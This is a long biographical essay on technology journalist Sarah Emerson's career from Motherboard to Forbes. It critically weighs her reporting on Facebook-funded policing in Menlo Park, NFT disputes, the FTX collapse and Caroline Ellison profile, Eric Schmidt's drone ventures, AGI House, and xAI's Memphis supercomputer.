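# Sarah Emerson: a technology journalist's career from Motherboard to Forbes

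## Early career at Motherboard, OneZero and BuzzFeed News

Sarah Emerson is a technology journalist in San Francisco. In 2019 she was a reporter at Motherboard, Vice's technology and science site. By 2020 she was writing for OneZero, Medium's technology publication, and in December 2021 she joined BuzzFeed News as a senior technology reporter. She later moved to Forbes, where she has covered the AI industry and the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX. *BuzzFeed News hires Emerson as a senior tech reporter* (Roush, 2021) lists earlier work at the animal-stories website The Dodo and the American conservation group The Wilderness Society, along with a bachelor's degree from the University of Hawaii at Manoa.

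### Motherboard

She drew on that background in her first technology job. Her Vice contributor page described her beat as "the environment, tech culture, and science oddities". In July 2019 she covered a report that 26 percent of references to climate change on US government websites had disappeared under Trump. In September she wrote about Kiselyovsk, a Siberian coal town with black snow, whose residents were asking Canada to accept them as environmental refugees. She also covered labor in the technology industry, including a story earlier that year about thirty Microsoft and GitHub employees who backed 996.ICU, a protest by Chinese developers against their working hours. Most of this was quick news work. Her page lists eight stories for July 2019 alone, two of them with co-authors, Becky Ferreira and Madeleine Gregory.

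Vice's *How Facebook Bought a Police Force* took much longer to produce. It ran on October 23, 2019, under Emerson's name alone, and Longform, a site that collected recommended long nonfiction, added it to its archive. The story is about a police patrol unit in Menlo Park, California, a city of 35,000 people where Facebook has its headquarters. The unit of five officers and a sergeant covered the area around the company's present and future campuses, and it existed because Facebook had offered to pay for it. Local newspapers had followed the city council's dealings with the company. Through a public records request, Emerson added hundreds of pages of notes, presentations, draft and final proposals, and emails between Facebook and the police over several years. Motherboard published the documents with the story so readers could check her account.

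Facebook had paid for policing in Menlo Park before. In 2013 it helped fund a police substation in Belle Haven, the city's poorest neighborhood, and a year later it gave the city $600,000 to employ a community safety officer there for up to five years. Discussion of a whole unit began around 2016. On February 4 of that year Dave Bertini, then a police commander and by 2019 the chief, emailed his boss a proposal, noting that Facebook had approached the department. In April a Facebook executive asked when officers would be available, as the company hoped to start in July. By September someone at the department had written in meeting notes that Facebook had been "very persistent". The city council did not hold its first study session on the unit until February 28, 2017, more than a year after Bertini's email.

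The official case for the unit was that the department needed more officers to maintain its ratio of one per 1,000 people in the city during the day. Facebook had about 14,700 employees in Menlo Park, and a planned complex would raise its capacity to 35,000. The city estimated that it would need another 17 sworn officers by 2040 to maintain the ratio. Bertini told Emerson that Facebook had offered the city "a jumpstart". The argument is reasonable, but the emails suggest that the company and the police were preparing it together. In March 2017 Marjorie Jackson, Facebook's director of global security services, wrote to the police chief that "we need to show" how growth would stretch the ratio without Facebook's initial support.

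Police gave terrorism as a second reason. Their proposal cited recent attacks and the lack of any deterrent at the campuses, and a later draft replaced "terrorist or terrorist inspired attacks" with the vaguer "threats against interests in this country". When Emerson asked Bertini about the concern, he stood by it and said it was only a matter of time before there was an armed intruder at Facebook. He had responded to the 2018 shooting at YouTube's offices in nearby San Bruno, and Facebook's headquarters had since had a bomb threat and a sarin scare.

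The form of the payment changed during the negotiation. Under a 2016 draft, Facebook would make an annual donation "for the express purposes of funding the Position(s)". Ray Mueller, then a councilman and mayor by 2019, had objected that accepting gifts from companies in exchange for city services was bad public policy, and the police acknowledged in writing that people might suspect preferential treatment. In September 2017 the council agreed that Facebook would instead pay $11.2 million into the city's unrestricted general fund. This was the estimated cost of the unit over five years, with a possible two-year extension.

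Mueller told Emerson that the city had no obligation to spend the money on police and could disband the unit if it wished. Anthony Harrison, a Facebook spokesperson, likewise said the city could use the money however it thought best for residents. Because the money went into the city's general fund, nobody could tell whether it paid for the patrol. Mueller defended this, saying it would be inappropriate for the city to track the money or for officers to believe that Facebook was covering their salaries.

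Critics were not persuaded. "You don't get to buy a police department," Chris Burbank of the Center for Policing Equity, a research group, told Emerson. J.T. Faraji, an activist in neighboring East Palo Alto, called the arrangement a privatization of the law, which Harrison denied. The headline reflects the critics' view and goes somewhat further than the evidence. Facebook did not command the Menlo Park police, and the money went through a budget that the council controlled. Emerson could document a narrower but still serious claim, that Facebook asked for a police unit around its offices, pressed for it over many months and helped build the public argument for it.

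The other half of the story was about the blue bicycles Facebook kept for employees, who left them around town, where other people rode them. In June 2015 company security guards reported two as stolen, and police arrested a Hispanic man. He turned out to be a Facebook contract worker, and according to the police file the company then asked that he not be charged. Facebook told Vice that it knew nothing of the incident. People in Belle Haven and East Palo Alto, both communities of color, said that officers were singling out their teenagers for riding the bikes, and in February 2019 dozens of residents met to discuss it. Facebook's representatives told the meeting that the company had never asked police to stop or arrest riders. Four days later Bertini ordered officers in a bulletin not to stop anyone merely for having a Facebook bicycle.

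In June 2019, a sergeant in the new unit emailed police management that Facebook had called dispatchers to say it would prosecute thefts in progress. Harrison said the company had explored prosecution but quickly dropped the idea in favor of a public awareness campaign. Bertini said his department was still discussing the matter with Facebook, which suspected organized theft, and that police would treat a conspiracy differently from a teenager on a borrowed bike. He denied racial profiling and pointed to his officers' training on implicit bias.

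The police email contradicts Facebook's blanket denial, at least about thefts in progress. The profiling charge depends on residents' accounts because there were no figures. In February 2019, community organizers had asked the department for data on stops, but in October it was still unclear how many young people officers had stopped.

Emerson repeatedly uses public records, meaning government documents that a reporter can obtain by request, and the Menlo Park story shows why they are useful. Officials wrote these emails for each other before any reporter was asking, and successive drafts preserve wording that they later reconsidered. But such records include only what is in the government's files, so Emerson could read what Facebook wrote to the police but not what its executives wrote to one another.

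She also used an unnamed source when reporting on Facebook's offer of $15,000 to employees who moved within ten miles of its campus. The offer excluded East Palo Alto and Belle Haven, which made it look as if Facebook was paying staff to avoid poorer neighborhoods. The source told her that city officials and community leaders had asked for the exclusion because they thought the bonus was driving gentrification. Readers cannot judge the source's motives, and the account favors the company, but leaving it out would have made the policy look worse than it may have been.

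Business filings and court filings matter more in stories about private firms, where there may be no city hall to ask. Business filings are company registration papers, which can show who owns or runs a firm even when its website does not. Court filings, the papers that parties submit in a lawsuit, can make contracts and private messages public, though a complaint is one side's allegation and proves nothing until the other side has answered it.

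### OneZero

Emerson's 2020 stories at OneZero included reporting on gig workers in the pandemic. These drivers and couriers find jobs through an app, and the companies treat them as independent contractors, a status that now had consequences for their health. In March, MIT Technology Review's *Coronavirus is revealing the gig economy’s sharp inequalities* (2020) described how technology companies were sending their own staff home, while drivers and couriers did not have that option and lacked the protections of permanent employees.

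She also wrote about a store that the ride-hailing company Lyft set up to sell protective equipment to its drivers. Lyft said the store helped drivers get masks and cleaning supplies, which had been hard to find, and that it made no profit on the sales. It was also giving drivers in several large cities free partitions to separate them from passengers, and planned to reach 60,000 drivers. Other drivers would be able to buy one.

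Whether Lyft's drivers should have had to buy masks at all mattered more than whether Lyft made money on them. American employers generally have to provide the safety equipment a job requires, but companies generally do not have to provide it to contractors. If Lyft's drivers were really employees, they should not have been paying for masks. In 2020, California was fighting over whether such drivers were employees. A state law that took effect in January had made it harder to class workers as contractors, and Lyft, Uber and other companies put Proposition 22 on the November ballot to exempt their drivers from it.

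After voters passed the measure, 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site, reported that Lyft was still selling equipment to drivers at cost. Lyft said it had also given away tens of thousands of masks, cleaning supplies and partitions. DoorDash, the delivery company, said its equipment was free. Under the new law, drivers received no pay for the time they spent cleaning their cars.

### BuzzFeed News

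Emerson started at BuzzFeed News in the last weeks of the boom in non-fungible tokens (NFTs). An NFT is an entry on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that records which account holds a particular digital item, often a cartoon. Sellers had begun to make further promises to NFT buyers, and in the spring of 2022 BuzzFeed News examined what those promises were worth.

BuzzFeed News' *Doctors Are Dropping Out Of This Medical NFT Project*, from April 2022, covered MetaDocs, which planned to sell pictures of cartoon doctors for about $570 each. The story's web address contains Emily Baker-White's name, and Emerson's part in it is unconfirmed. Buyers were to earn tokens for each day they held a picture and exchange them for messages, group question sessions or video calls with doctors famous on TikTok and Instagram. But MetaDocs had no license to provide telemedicine, and its doctors could not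 legally diagnose buyers, prescribe to them or give them personal medical advice. The founder, Sina Joorabchi, an ear, nose and throat doctor, replied that "value isn't just medical care" and that buyers could talk to the doctors about whatever they liked.

The reporters compared versions of the project's white paper, which set out its plans, and found at least nine physicians missing from later ones. Two of them, Karan Rajan and Muneeb Shah, said they had never consented to appear. The reporters also found that a MetaDocs doctor had told a member who asked about diet sweeteners on the project's chat server that they might lead to cancer. He added that he had no research to back this up and was going on "what I've heard through the grapevines". The channel carried no warning that such remarks were not medical advice.

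Soon after BuzzFeed News began interviewing the founders, the channel disappeared. A cofounder said they had decided to be more protective, and the project's lawyer was drafting a waiver for users to sign. Joorabchi later told members that the episode was a lesson "to walk before we attempt to run". The story shows a business selling access to doctors before it had worked out what those doctors were allowed to do, or in some cases whether they had agreed to take part. It does not identify anyone harmed by the advice.

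The copyright terms for the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a collection of cartoon ape NFTs from the company Yuga Labs, let the holder of each NFT use its picture commercially. The actor Seth Green had built an animated series, *White Horse Tavern*, around his ape. On May 8, 2022, a scammer tricked him with a fake website and took four of his NFTs, including the ape.

On May 24, BuzzFeed News published a story about this, which the newsletter writer Ed Zitron credited to Emerson in *Intellectual Property and the Apes of Wrath*. Slashdot's *Someone Stole Seth Green's Bored Ape* reproduced much of it. Blockchain transactions, which anyone can read, served as evidence much as city emails had in Menlo Park. They showed that the scammer sold the ape for more than $200,000 to a collector who went by DarkWing84. The marketplace OpenSea said it could not freeze tokens on the blockchain but had blocked trading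 of the stolen ones on its site. Green did not answer a tweet asking about the show.

Emerson wrote, without qualification, that Green had lost the commercial rights to his main character to someone else. Daniel Dubin, the lawyer she quoted, was more careful, saying that a new owner who wanted to cause trouble for Green "probably could". Zitron accepted the stronger claim, which was also the one that spread online.

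In Fordham IPLJ's *Seth Green's Stolen Bored Ape* (2023), the law student Joshua Rosenberg argued that Green may never have lost the rights to his ape. American courts have long held, in cases about stolen paintings, that a thief cannot pass on good title, and under New York law, which governs sales on OpenSea, buyers are expected to investigate where a work came from. However, under Yuga Labs' terms the blockchain alone determines who owns an ape, and proposed changes to American commercial law would protect someone who buys a digital asset in good faith, without notice of an earlier claim.

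So whether DarkWing84 knew of the theft could matter a great deal. Rosenberg's article is inconsistent about the timing, placing the purchase long before Green's public complaint in one passage and after it in another. Know Your Meme's *Seth Green's Stolen Bored Ape* supports the first version, because Green's May 17 tweet announcing the theft already addressed DarkWing84 as the buyer.

BuzzFeed News published two more stories on the affair, but neither can be firmly credited to Emerson. On May 25 it reached DarkWing84, who also used the name Mr Cheese, and ran the interview under a headline saying the owner had no plans to return the ape. Know Your Meme called the headline misleading, with some justification, since DarkWing84 had told the reporter, "I'm happy to chat to Seth directly."

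They did talk, and in June Green bought the ape back for 165 ether, then worth about $297,000, according to The Block's *Seth Green pays nearly $300,000 to recover stolen Bored Ape* (2022), which cited BuzzFeed News. The Block described Mr Cheese as the alleged thief, apparently confusing him with the scammer who had sold him the ape. Green had said he was looking forward to "precedent setting debates" over who owned the character, but he paid instead of suing, and no court ruled on the question.

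## Move to Forbes and reporting on the FTX collapse

Emerson had been at BuzzFeed News for about six months when Forbes hired her. In May 2022 her editor, John Paczkowski, who oversaw technology and business coverage at BuzzFeed News, agreed to run technology coverage at Forbes from July 11 (Roush, 2022, *Forbes hires Paczkowski from BuzzFeed News*). On June 22 Randall Lane, Forbes' chief content officer, told his staff in a memo that four of his new editor's journalists would follow Paczkowski to Forbes (Roush, 2022, *Forbes hires four BuzzFeed tech news staffers*). Katharine Schwab, Paczkowski's deputy, would be a senior editor, and Emerson, Emily Baker-White and Richard Nieva would be writers.

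Lane said only that Emerson would start in "the coming weeks" as a writer. Baker-White has been at Forbes since July 2022, according to NYFWA, a New York association of financial writers, and Emerson probably started around the same time. She was there by mid-November, when her name was on a Forbes story about the crypto exchange FTX.

The memo praised her "quick, smart scoops and long-term features" and jokingly suggested that colleagues ask her who stole Seth Green's Bored Ape. A new employer's praise is weak evidence of the quality of her work, but the joke supports Zitron's statement that the Bored Ape story was hers.

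### The collapse of FTX

FTX was an exchange where more than a million customers traded and stored cryptocurrency. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned 90 percent of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was secretly using billions of dollars of those customers' deposits. On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda held a large amount of a token FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay them all, and both companies filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

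### The profile of Caroline Ellison

The following week, David Jeans, Sarah Emerson, Richard Nieva and Michael del Castillo profiled Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, for Forbes. The story doesn't show who reported which part, so its discoveries and mistakes can't be attributed to Emerson alone.

Ellison did not respond to requests for comment. The reporters spoke to eight people who had known her and used Forbes' own files. The magazine had interviewed Ellison in October 2021 and still had her application for 30 Under 30, its annual list of successful young people. She and Sam Trabucco, then her co-chief executive, had appeared on the list soon afterwards. The interview and application, both previously unpublished, gave the story something close to Ellison's own account while she was talking to nobody.

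Two of the people who described Ellison spoke under their own names. Ruth Starkman, who had taught her at Stanford, called her "bright, focused, very mathy" and found it hard to connect that student with an alleged fraud. Tom Gill had worked with Ellison and Bankman-Fried at Jane Street, the trading firm where the two met. Alameda's former employees and business contacts spoke anonymously.

Their accounts make Alameda sound improvised. Ellison told Forbes that when she arrived in 2018, the attitude was "we don't really know what we're doing". After moving to Hong Kong, the firm went through half a dozen shared offices in a few months and rented one of them only to store beanbags. By 2021 it was trading about $5 billion a day. Ellison signed the agreement with one project that Alameda funded, but the project's head never dealt with her.

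A former employee also said that Trabucco had stepped down in April 2022, though he did not announce it until August. The Block's *Who is Alameda's Caroline Ellison?* (2022), a profile from the same week, reports that she took over alone in August. If the former employee was right, Ellison was already running Alameda by herself, without outsiders knowing, as crypto prices fell that spring.

Jeans and colleagues made risk their main theme. They opened with Ellison's application, in which she said she would tell her younger self to be "less risk-averse", and called the advice a "stunningly ironic epitaph". They also quoted a May 2022 podcast in which she said that "being comfortable with risk is very important", that she would change nothing about her career and that she had "gotten fairly lucky". An early Alameda employee said the firm's leaders "never lived in a world where they weren't risking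 a lot."

Most of Ellison's remarks are things a trader at an honest firm might say, though they sound damning after a bankruptcy. The employee, who watched the firm from inside, is a better witness, but readers cannot check who the person was or why they left. A taste for risk explains how Alameda could lose a great deal of money, but not why the money belonged to FTX's customers, who had not agreed to lend it.

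On that point the profile relied on what others had reported, qualified with "allegedly" and "reportedly". The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times had more direct early evidence from unnamed sources, who described a staff meeting on November 9 at which Ellison said that FTX had used customers' money to help Alameda meet its debts and that she, Bankman-Fried and two other executives had known.

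### Effective altruism: belief or cover

The profile also discussed effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Some members take highly paid jobs so they can donate more, which they call earning to give. Ellison had been vice president of Stanford's effective altruism club. When Bankman-Fried recruited her over coffee in California in 2018, he presented Alameda as a way to earn billions for charity. Other executives at the firm shared the interest. Bankman-Fried credited Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start the movement, with persuading him to get rich in order to do good. MacAskill had joined FTX's philanthropic Future Fund and resigned as the exchange failed.

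Jeans and colleagues wrote that there was now doubt over whether Ellison, Bankman-Fried and their circle believed in any of this or had used it to shield wrongdoing. They had three pieces of evidence, none of them strong against Ellison herself:

- Bankman-Fried had just answered "yeah" when a Vox reporter asked whether his talk about ethics was "mostly a front". That is an admission about him, and he made it days after his company had failed.
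- Ellison appeared to have renamed her blog "Fake Charity Nerd Girl". The reporters themselves allowed that this might be sardonic.
- Gill called the idea of getting extremely rich in order to give the money away "incredibly self-serving". But he also said that she and Bankman-Fried were "very much into" effective altruism and that this was typical at Jane Street, which sounds more like sincerity than pretense.

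A third possibility, arguably more troubling for the movement, is that Ellison and Bankman-Fried believed in the cause, and that the belief made it easier to take other people's money. A person familiar with both companies told The Block that the two wanted to change the world and were "willing to justify anything to do so". This is also one unnamed person's opinion, but it fits the facts in the Forbes profile at least as well as the idea that the cause was a front. Ellison joined the Stanford club years before Alameda existed, when there was no fraud to hide.

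Her finances are inconclusive. She had no equity in Alameda and only 0.5 percent of FTX, though that stake was worth $160 million on paper at the exchange's $32 billion valuation. In August 2026, after leaving prison, she joined Manifund, a nonprofit that helps people starting charities find donors and that had taken money from FTX and Alameda. Joining Manifund is some evidence that her interest in charity was real, but not that it restrained her at Alameda.

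### The correction and the critics

Forbes first published the profile under the headline "'Queen Caroline': The 'Fake Charity Nerd Girl' Behind The FTX Collapse". A blog post from the next day, *Great Moments in Journalism* (2022), preserves that headline and a passage that Forbes later removed. According to the passage, Ellison had defenders among followers of the far-right political theorist Curtis Yarvin, many of whom gathered on Urbit, a peer-to-peer platform he created. They called her "Queen Caroline" and blamed Trabucco for Alameda's failure. The reporters attributed part of this to "one of her online supporters".

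Forbes then removed the "Queen Caroline" details from the story and updated the headline. It explained in a correction that a source who had confirmed the details "now claims them to be false". It also fixed a misattributed quotation about "genetic differences between groups of humans" and changed the name of Ellison's teacher from Ruth Ackerman to Ruth Starkman.

The quotation was the more serious of the two errors because it concerned race. Forbes did not say whose words it had quoted. The corrected story still says that Ellison mused about race science on a deleted college blog, and it quotes a post about genetic differences between Indian people from different provinces and castes. The blog was unsigned. The Block, which also discussed posts from a Tumblr account linked to Ellison, noted that she had not confirmed the account was hers. Forbes relied on a "close associate" who said the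 blog was hers. The associate may well be right, but this is one unnamed person's confirmation, the same sort of evidence that had just proved unreliable for "Queen Caroline".

Conservative writers made several complaints. David Strom of the site Hot Air, whom *Great Moments in Journalism* quoted at length, mocked Forbes for portraying FTX as right-wing. The removed passage did not go that far, since it was about some of Ellison's online admirers and called them an "unlikely group". But Forbes had given space and a headline to a fan club on evidence that did not hold up, and it addressed this complaint in its correction by deleting the passage.

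The correction does not address Strom's other objection, that Forbes had helped make Bankman-Fried famous and was now protecting itself. He had a point, because the reporters disclosed that Ellison had been on the 30 Under 30 list and made good use of her application, but did not ask how Forbes had come to choose her. Forbes partly answered that question a year later, when it put her in a "Hall of Shame" of ten picks it wished it could take back. *Great Moments in Journalism* also accused Bankman-Fried more broadly of buying good press with grants to news organizations. It gave details of only one recipient, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, and offered no evidence that he had paid Forbes.

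The Daily Wire's *‘Queen Caroline’* called the profile flattering in its headline. The profile's stories about Harry Potter and math contests are affectionate, but Jeans and colleagues also wrote that Ellison had been drawn into "bullshit, deceit and desperation".

The remaining complaint was about the correction itself. Survival Magazine's *Forbes Gets Punked*, a partisan and not very reliable account, claimed that the source was playing a prank and that Forbes had run a one-sentence correction without admitting what happened. The note now has five sentences, so either the magazine was careless or Forbes added to it. A prank would be consistent with a source who confirmed something and then called it false, but Forbes did not describe it as one. Forbes stated what it had removed, but did not explain how the claim had got through its checks or whether anyone else had supported it.

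### How the criminal cases ended

Ellison pleaded guilty to fraud and conspiracy in December 2022, a month after the profile, and admitted that she and others had conspired to steal billions of dollars from FTX's customers. She testified against Bankman-Fried in October 2023, and in November a jury convicted him on all seven counts. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. In September 2024 he sentenced Ellison to two years. He called her cooperation "very, very substantial" but said the crime was too large for her to avoid prison. She served fourteen months and was free by late January 2026.

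On June 12, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction. The judges wrote that he had used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank" while telling customers their money was safe (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Kaplan had put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Bankman-Fried had applied for a presidential pardon that week (ABC News, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*).

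The courts therefore confirmed the central allegation, which Jeans and colleagues had stated cautiously. The courts' sentences also fit the corrected story better than the first headline, which had put Ellison "behind" the collapse. The corrected story introduces her as one of the "supporting players".

### Movement DAO

In March 2023, Forbes covered another crypto dispute, a lawsuit in which Ryan Breslow, co-founder of the online checkout company Bolt, alleged that about $10.5 million had been taken from Movement DAO. Emerson's role in the story is unconfirmed.

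A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that runs itself through software on a blockchain. Greenberg Traurig's *In Decentralized Finance, DAOs Are People Too* quotes a trading platform's definition, which stresses that users manage the code collectively. This shared control makes it hard to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2023) wrote that April that recent cases were changing how courts decide which people and organizations are liable for a DAO's actions. In June, a federal judge in California ruled in a default judgment that Ooki DAO counted as a person under American commodities law. Breslow's complaint was about a more familiar question, whether somebody had taken money that was not theirs, and gives only his side.

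## Forbes reporting on AI companies and their leaders

In January 2024 Emerson and Richard Nieva, who had moved to Forbes with her from BuzzFeed News, reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was quietly building a company to make AI-guided attack drones. He called it White Stork, after Ukraine's national bird. The story circulated widely in reposts that didn't name the reporters, but HotHardware's *Former Google CEO Allegedly Developing Suicide Attack Drones For Ukraine War* credits both.

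### Eric Schmidt's private ventures

White Stork wanted a drone that was easy to mass-produce and could find its target with a camera. Both armies in Ukraine jam GPS and radio signals, which can leave an ordinary drone unable to determine its position or receive its pilot's commands. A drone with onboard AI can recognize a target through its camera and fly the last stretch on its own. Gizmodo's *Former Google CEO Gets Into the AI-Powered Kamikaze Drone Business* called the drones "kamikaze" because they destroy themselves on impact, and reported that the company hoped to sell them for Ukraine's war effort.

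An operator who has lost contact with a drone also cannot call it off. The description that HotHardware quoted from Forbes does not make clear how much White Stork's software would automate. A soldier might select the target before launch and leave only the steering to the software, or the software might select the target too, which would be a much bigger step.

Emerson and Nieva used business filings in Delaware and Estonia to trace the company through a network of limited liability companies. Delaware lets people register these companies without naming the owners, so a search there often finds only a lawyer's or agent's address. Estonia's public register lists directors and shareholders, so a reporter who can connect a Delaware company to an Estonian one may find in the Estonian filing the names missing from the Delaware one. Neither filing is likely to describe the product in detail.

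Schmidt had also published articles promoting drones as weapons, particularly in Ukraine, and Emerson and Nieva pointed out that these did not disclose his own drone venture. This was probably the most important point in the story. Schmidt had more authority than most commentators because he had chaired the Defense Department's Innovation Board and led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which delivered its final report to the US government in 2021. His advice may well have been sincere and may have been right, but editors and readers needed to know that he stood to profit if governments followed it.

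HotHardware called White Stork "seemingly an open secret", given Schmidt's public enthusiasm for military drones. That is fair for people who followed the industry, but someone reading one of his op-eds would have had no way of knowing about White Stork.

The question of a conflict of interest came up again in April 2024, when Schmidt wrote an op-ed urging Congress to pass an aid package with $60 billion for Ukraine, White Stork's intended customer, as Business Insider noted. Forbes had already exposed the company, so readers could at least have found out about the conflict.

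Forbes published a follow-up in June, although Emerson's byline on it is unconfirmed. The company had changed its name to Project Eagle and was working in Menlo Park, the city whose police Emerson had investigated in 2019. According to DroneXL's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s Stealth Venture Accelerates Development* (2024), it had hired people from Apple, SpaceX and Google, and was working with Ukraine's defense ministry to test prototypes at the front. Business Insider reported that the company was also testing at Hillspire, the family office that manages Schmidt's wealth, and had recruited from the federal government and his nonprofit, Schmidt Futures. Schmidt's representative declined to comment.

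The evidence for the tests came from unnamed sources, so readers had to take it on trust. A reporter probably could not have got the information otherwise, since the company was private and the other party was a ministry at war. The account became more believable in July 2025, when Schmidt joined President Volodymyr Zelensky in Denmark for the signing of an agreement for Schmidt's drone company, now called Swift Beat, to supply Ukraine with drones. Zelensky's office said the number would be in the hundreds of thousands that year.

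In January 2025 Forbes reported on Hooglee, another quiet Schmidt venture, again without a confirmed byline for Emerson. Hooglee was an AI video and social media startup that received funding and office space from Hillspire, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt reportedly working on new AI video* (2025). On its website, Hooglee promised to "change the way people connect through the power of AI and video", but the site did not mention Schmidt or any staff.

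Hooglee matters less than White Stork because rich people often fund startups, many startups keep quiet before they have a product, and Schmidt had not been lobbying Congress about video apps. But the story shows that he was using his family office in much the same way for a consumer business as for a weapons company. A family office has no outside shareholders to inform, so the public may learn what it is building only if a journalist finds out.

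### AGI House

In May 2024 Emerson, Kenrick Cai and Emily Baker-White reported on a dispute over AGI House, a mansion in the wealthy town of Hillsborough, south of San Francisco, where AI founders and researchers lived together and held events. The name refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. By then two houses used the name, one associated with Rocky Yu and the other with Jeremy Nixon, and the two men gave different accounts of how it began. The reporters visited both houses and drew on town records and both men's accounts.

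Nixon, a former Google researcher, co-founded a San Francisco group house called Genesis around 2019. In 2022 he rented the Hillsborough mansion and opened it as NeoGenesis with Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, according to court records cited in Tech Times UK's *Woman Climbed Gate to Escape Notorious AI Hacker House* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. Nixon wanted a home for "some of the most exceptional founders, researchers, scientists and technologists". Some residents paid up to $10,000 a month for a room. He said he came up with the new name after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

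Nixon and Yu disagree about what happened next. Nixon says he hired Yu as house manager and that Yu took the brand from him. Yu accepts Nixon as a co-founder but says Nixon abandoned the project, then wanted to return when he saw how well it was doing, and opened his own version. On May 7, 2024, the month of the Forbes story, Nixon posted his account of the project's origins on X and announced AGI House Global, with houses in New York, London, Seoul and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

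The two men took their dispute to federal court at the end of 2025. AGI House LLC, which Yu alone owns, sued first, alleging that Nixon was infringing its trademark. Nixon filed his own suit on December 17, accusing Yu of trying to "rewrite the founding story of AGI House." Bloomberg Law's *‘AGI House’ AI Event Trademark Fight Expands With Countersuit* (2025) reported both suits. Daily Journal's *Entrepreneur says manager stole AI mansion, denying he abandoned it* (2025) reported Nixon's claims that he had rented a $58 million mansion to make a dream house for AI developers, and that the manager stole the business, froze him out and took its domains.

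Under American law, trademark rights come from using a name in business, not from inventing it. An owner who stops using the name and does not intend to resume can lose those rights. Nixon's claim to have invented "AGI House" may therefore matter less than Yu's role when he ran events under that name. If Yu was Nixon's employee, his work probably built up a brand that belonged to Nixon. If Nixon had already given up the brand, Yu has a good argument that it became his. No ruling on this is known.

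By September 2026 Hillsborough police had logged 37 incidents at the house since 2022, at least 17 of them about large parties and events, according to Tech Times UK. Police also received at least four requests in 2025 to check on someone's welfare there. In one police report, a woman who called from a Lyft at 2:22 a.m. said that a male resident had trapped her at the property and kept pressing her to have sex after she repeatedly refused. She got out by climbing over a gate.

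The New York Times identified at least ten such group houses in the Bay Area and found allegations of harassment and rape at some of them. One woman filed a police report in December 2021 accusing a former member of Genesis, Nixon's earlier house, of rape, and the case is still under investigation. These allegations make the question of who was responsible for what happened inside AGI House look more important than the fight over who founded it. They are still only allegations, however, and a log of 37 calls over four years, about half of them concerning parties, does not prove that a house is dangerous.

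The story is mostly about people who treated AGI as an opportunity and a sign of belonging. Two organizers thought the name was worth fighting over because a house called AGI could attract founders, investors and well-known researchers. People there also thought about the risks. In late 2025, AGI House wrote in its newsletter about a lunch where its founders discussed regulation with Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, and Chris Kelly, formerly Facebook's general counsel.

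The group debated whether early rules might aim at the wrong problems, and noted that car safety rules came decades after cars. This argument is common in the industry but not very reassuring, because a great many people died in crashes during those decades. In 2025, the newsletter also said that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, were less advanced than the headlines implied. Agents have improved a lot since then.

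The newsletter did concede one serious problem with limited liability companies. Their owners can generally lose only what they invest, so if a company's AI does more damage than the company can pay for, the victims bear the rest. The group thought that AI would harm society in ways this framework could not contain, and that nobody had worked out how to align everyone's incentives.

### Elon Musk's companies

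On June 5, 2024, the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, announced that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, would build an enormous supercomputer in the city. The machine, Colossus, would power xAI's chatbot, Grok. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, the councilwoman for the district, found out from the evening news. Other council members heard that day or the night before. The mayor, the chamber and utility officials had known earlier.

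Forbes reported that officials at the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had signed nondisclosure agreements that barred them from discussing the project. That September, the NPR story *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (Michigan Public, 2024) credited Forbes with first reporting the agreements, which the utility's spokeswoman confirmed. NPR did not name the Forbes reporters, and Emerson's part in the Forbes story is unconfirmed.

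Companies looking for a site often ask for NDAs to keep their plans from competitors and landowners. But MLGW belongs to the city, and at full capacity the first phase of xAI's project would need 150 megawatts of electricity from it, enough for about 100,000 homes, and a million gallons of water a day. The people best placed to explain the effects to residents had agreed not to discuss the project. MLGW published fact sheets and took part in a community forum only after people complained.

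In Memphis, xAI took over a building that was nearly ready for a data center. The 785,000-square-foot former Electrolux factory had heavy power lines and a cooling tower, and its industrial park already had major utility connections. Connecting a data center this big to the grid usually takes years. Musk said Colossus, the data center xAI built there, took 122 days from start to finish.

Officials also liked the terms. Mayor Paul Young said xAI had asked for no incentives and would pay its property taxes in full. MLGW expected the extra electricity sales to bring Memphis $500,000 a year and said the project would create 300 jobs, though it was unclear how many would be permanent. But ProPublica reported in August 2025 that because xAI had not sought tax breaks, no government body or elected official had to review the deal. The chamber held that a private business had no obligation to ask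 residents what they thought.

That is true, but the public had already paid for much of the site. According to MLGW, a $97 million state grant in 2010 helped build the factory, along with $3.1 million for training and a 75 percent cut in local property tax for 15 years. This support came long before xAI existed, but the company benefited from a building that taxpayers had helped fund.

Musk and xAI did not answer NPR's requests for comment. NPR also filed a public records request for MLGW's seven contracts with xAI, but the utility denied it because the requester was not a Tennessee citizen. A Forbes reporter in San Francisco would have the same problem. Emerson could get hundreds of pages about Facebook from Menlo Park, but an outsider might need a source or a local partner to get similar documents in Memphis.

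The argument soon moved from secrecy to air pollution. Gas turbines started to appear beside the factory in June 2024, and by September there were at least 18, enough to power about 50,000 homes. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, estimated that they could emit 130 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and none had an air permit. The county health department said it had no authority over portable turbines unless they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. It referred the case to the federal Environmental Protection Agency, which said it was "looking into the matter".

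Nearby neighborhoods, several of them historically Black, had high asthma rates and bad air from the surrounding industry long before the turbines arrived. Residents complained that xAI was adding to these problems without having asked anyone. KeShaun Pearson, who runs Memphis Community Against Pollution, told NPR that xAI had deemed residents "not even valuable enough to have a conversation with".

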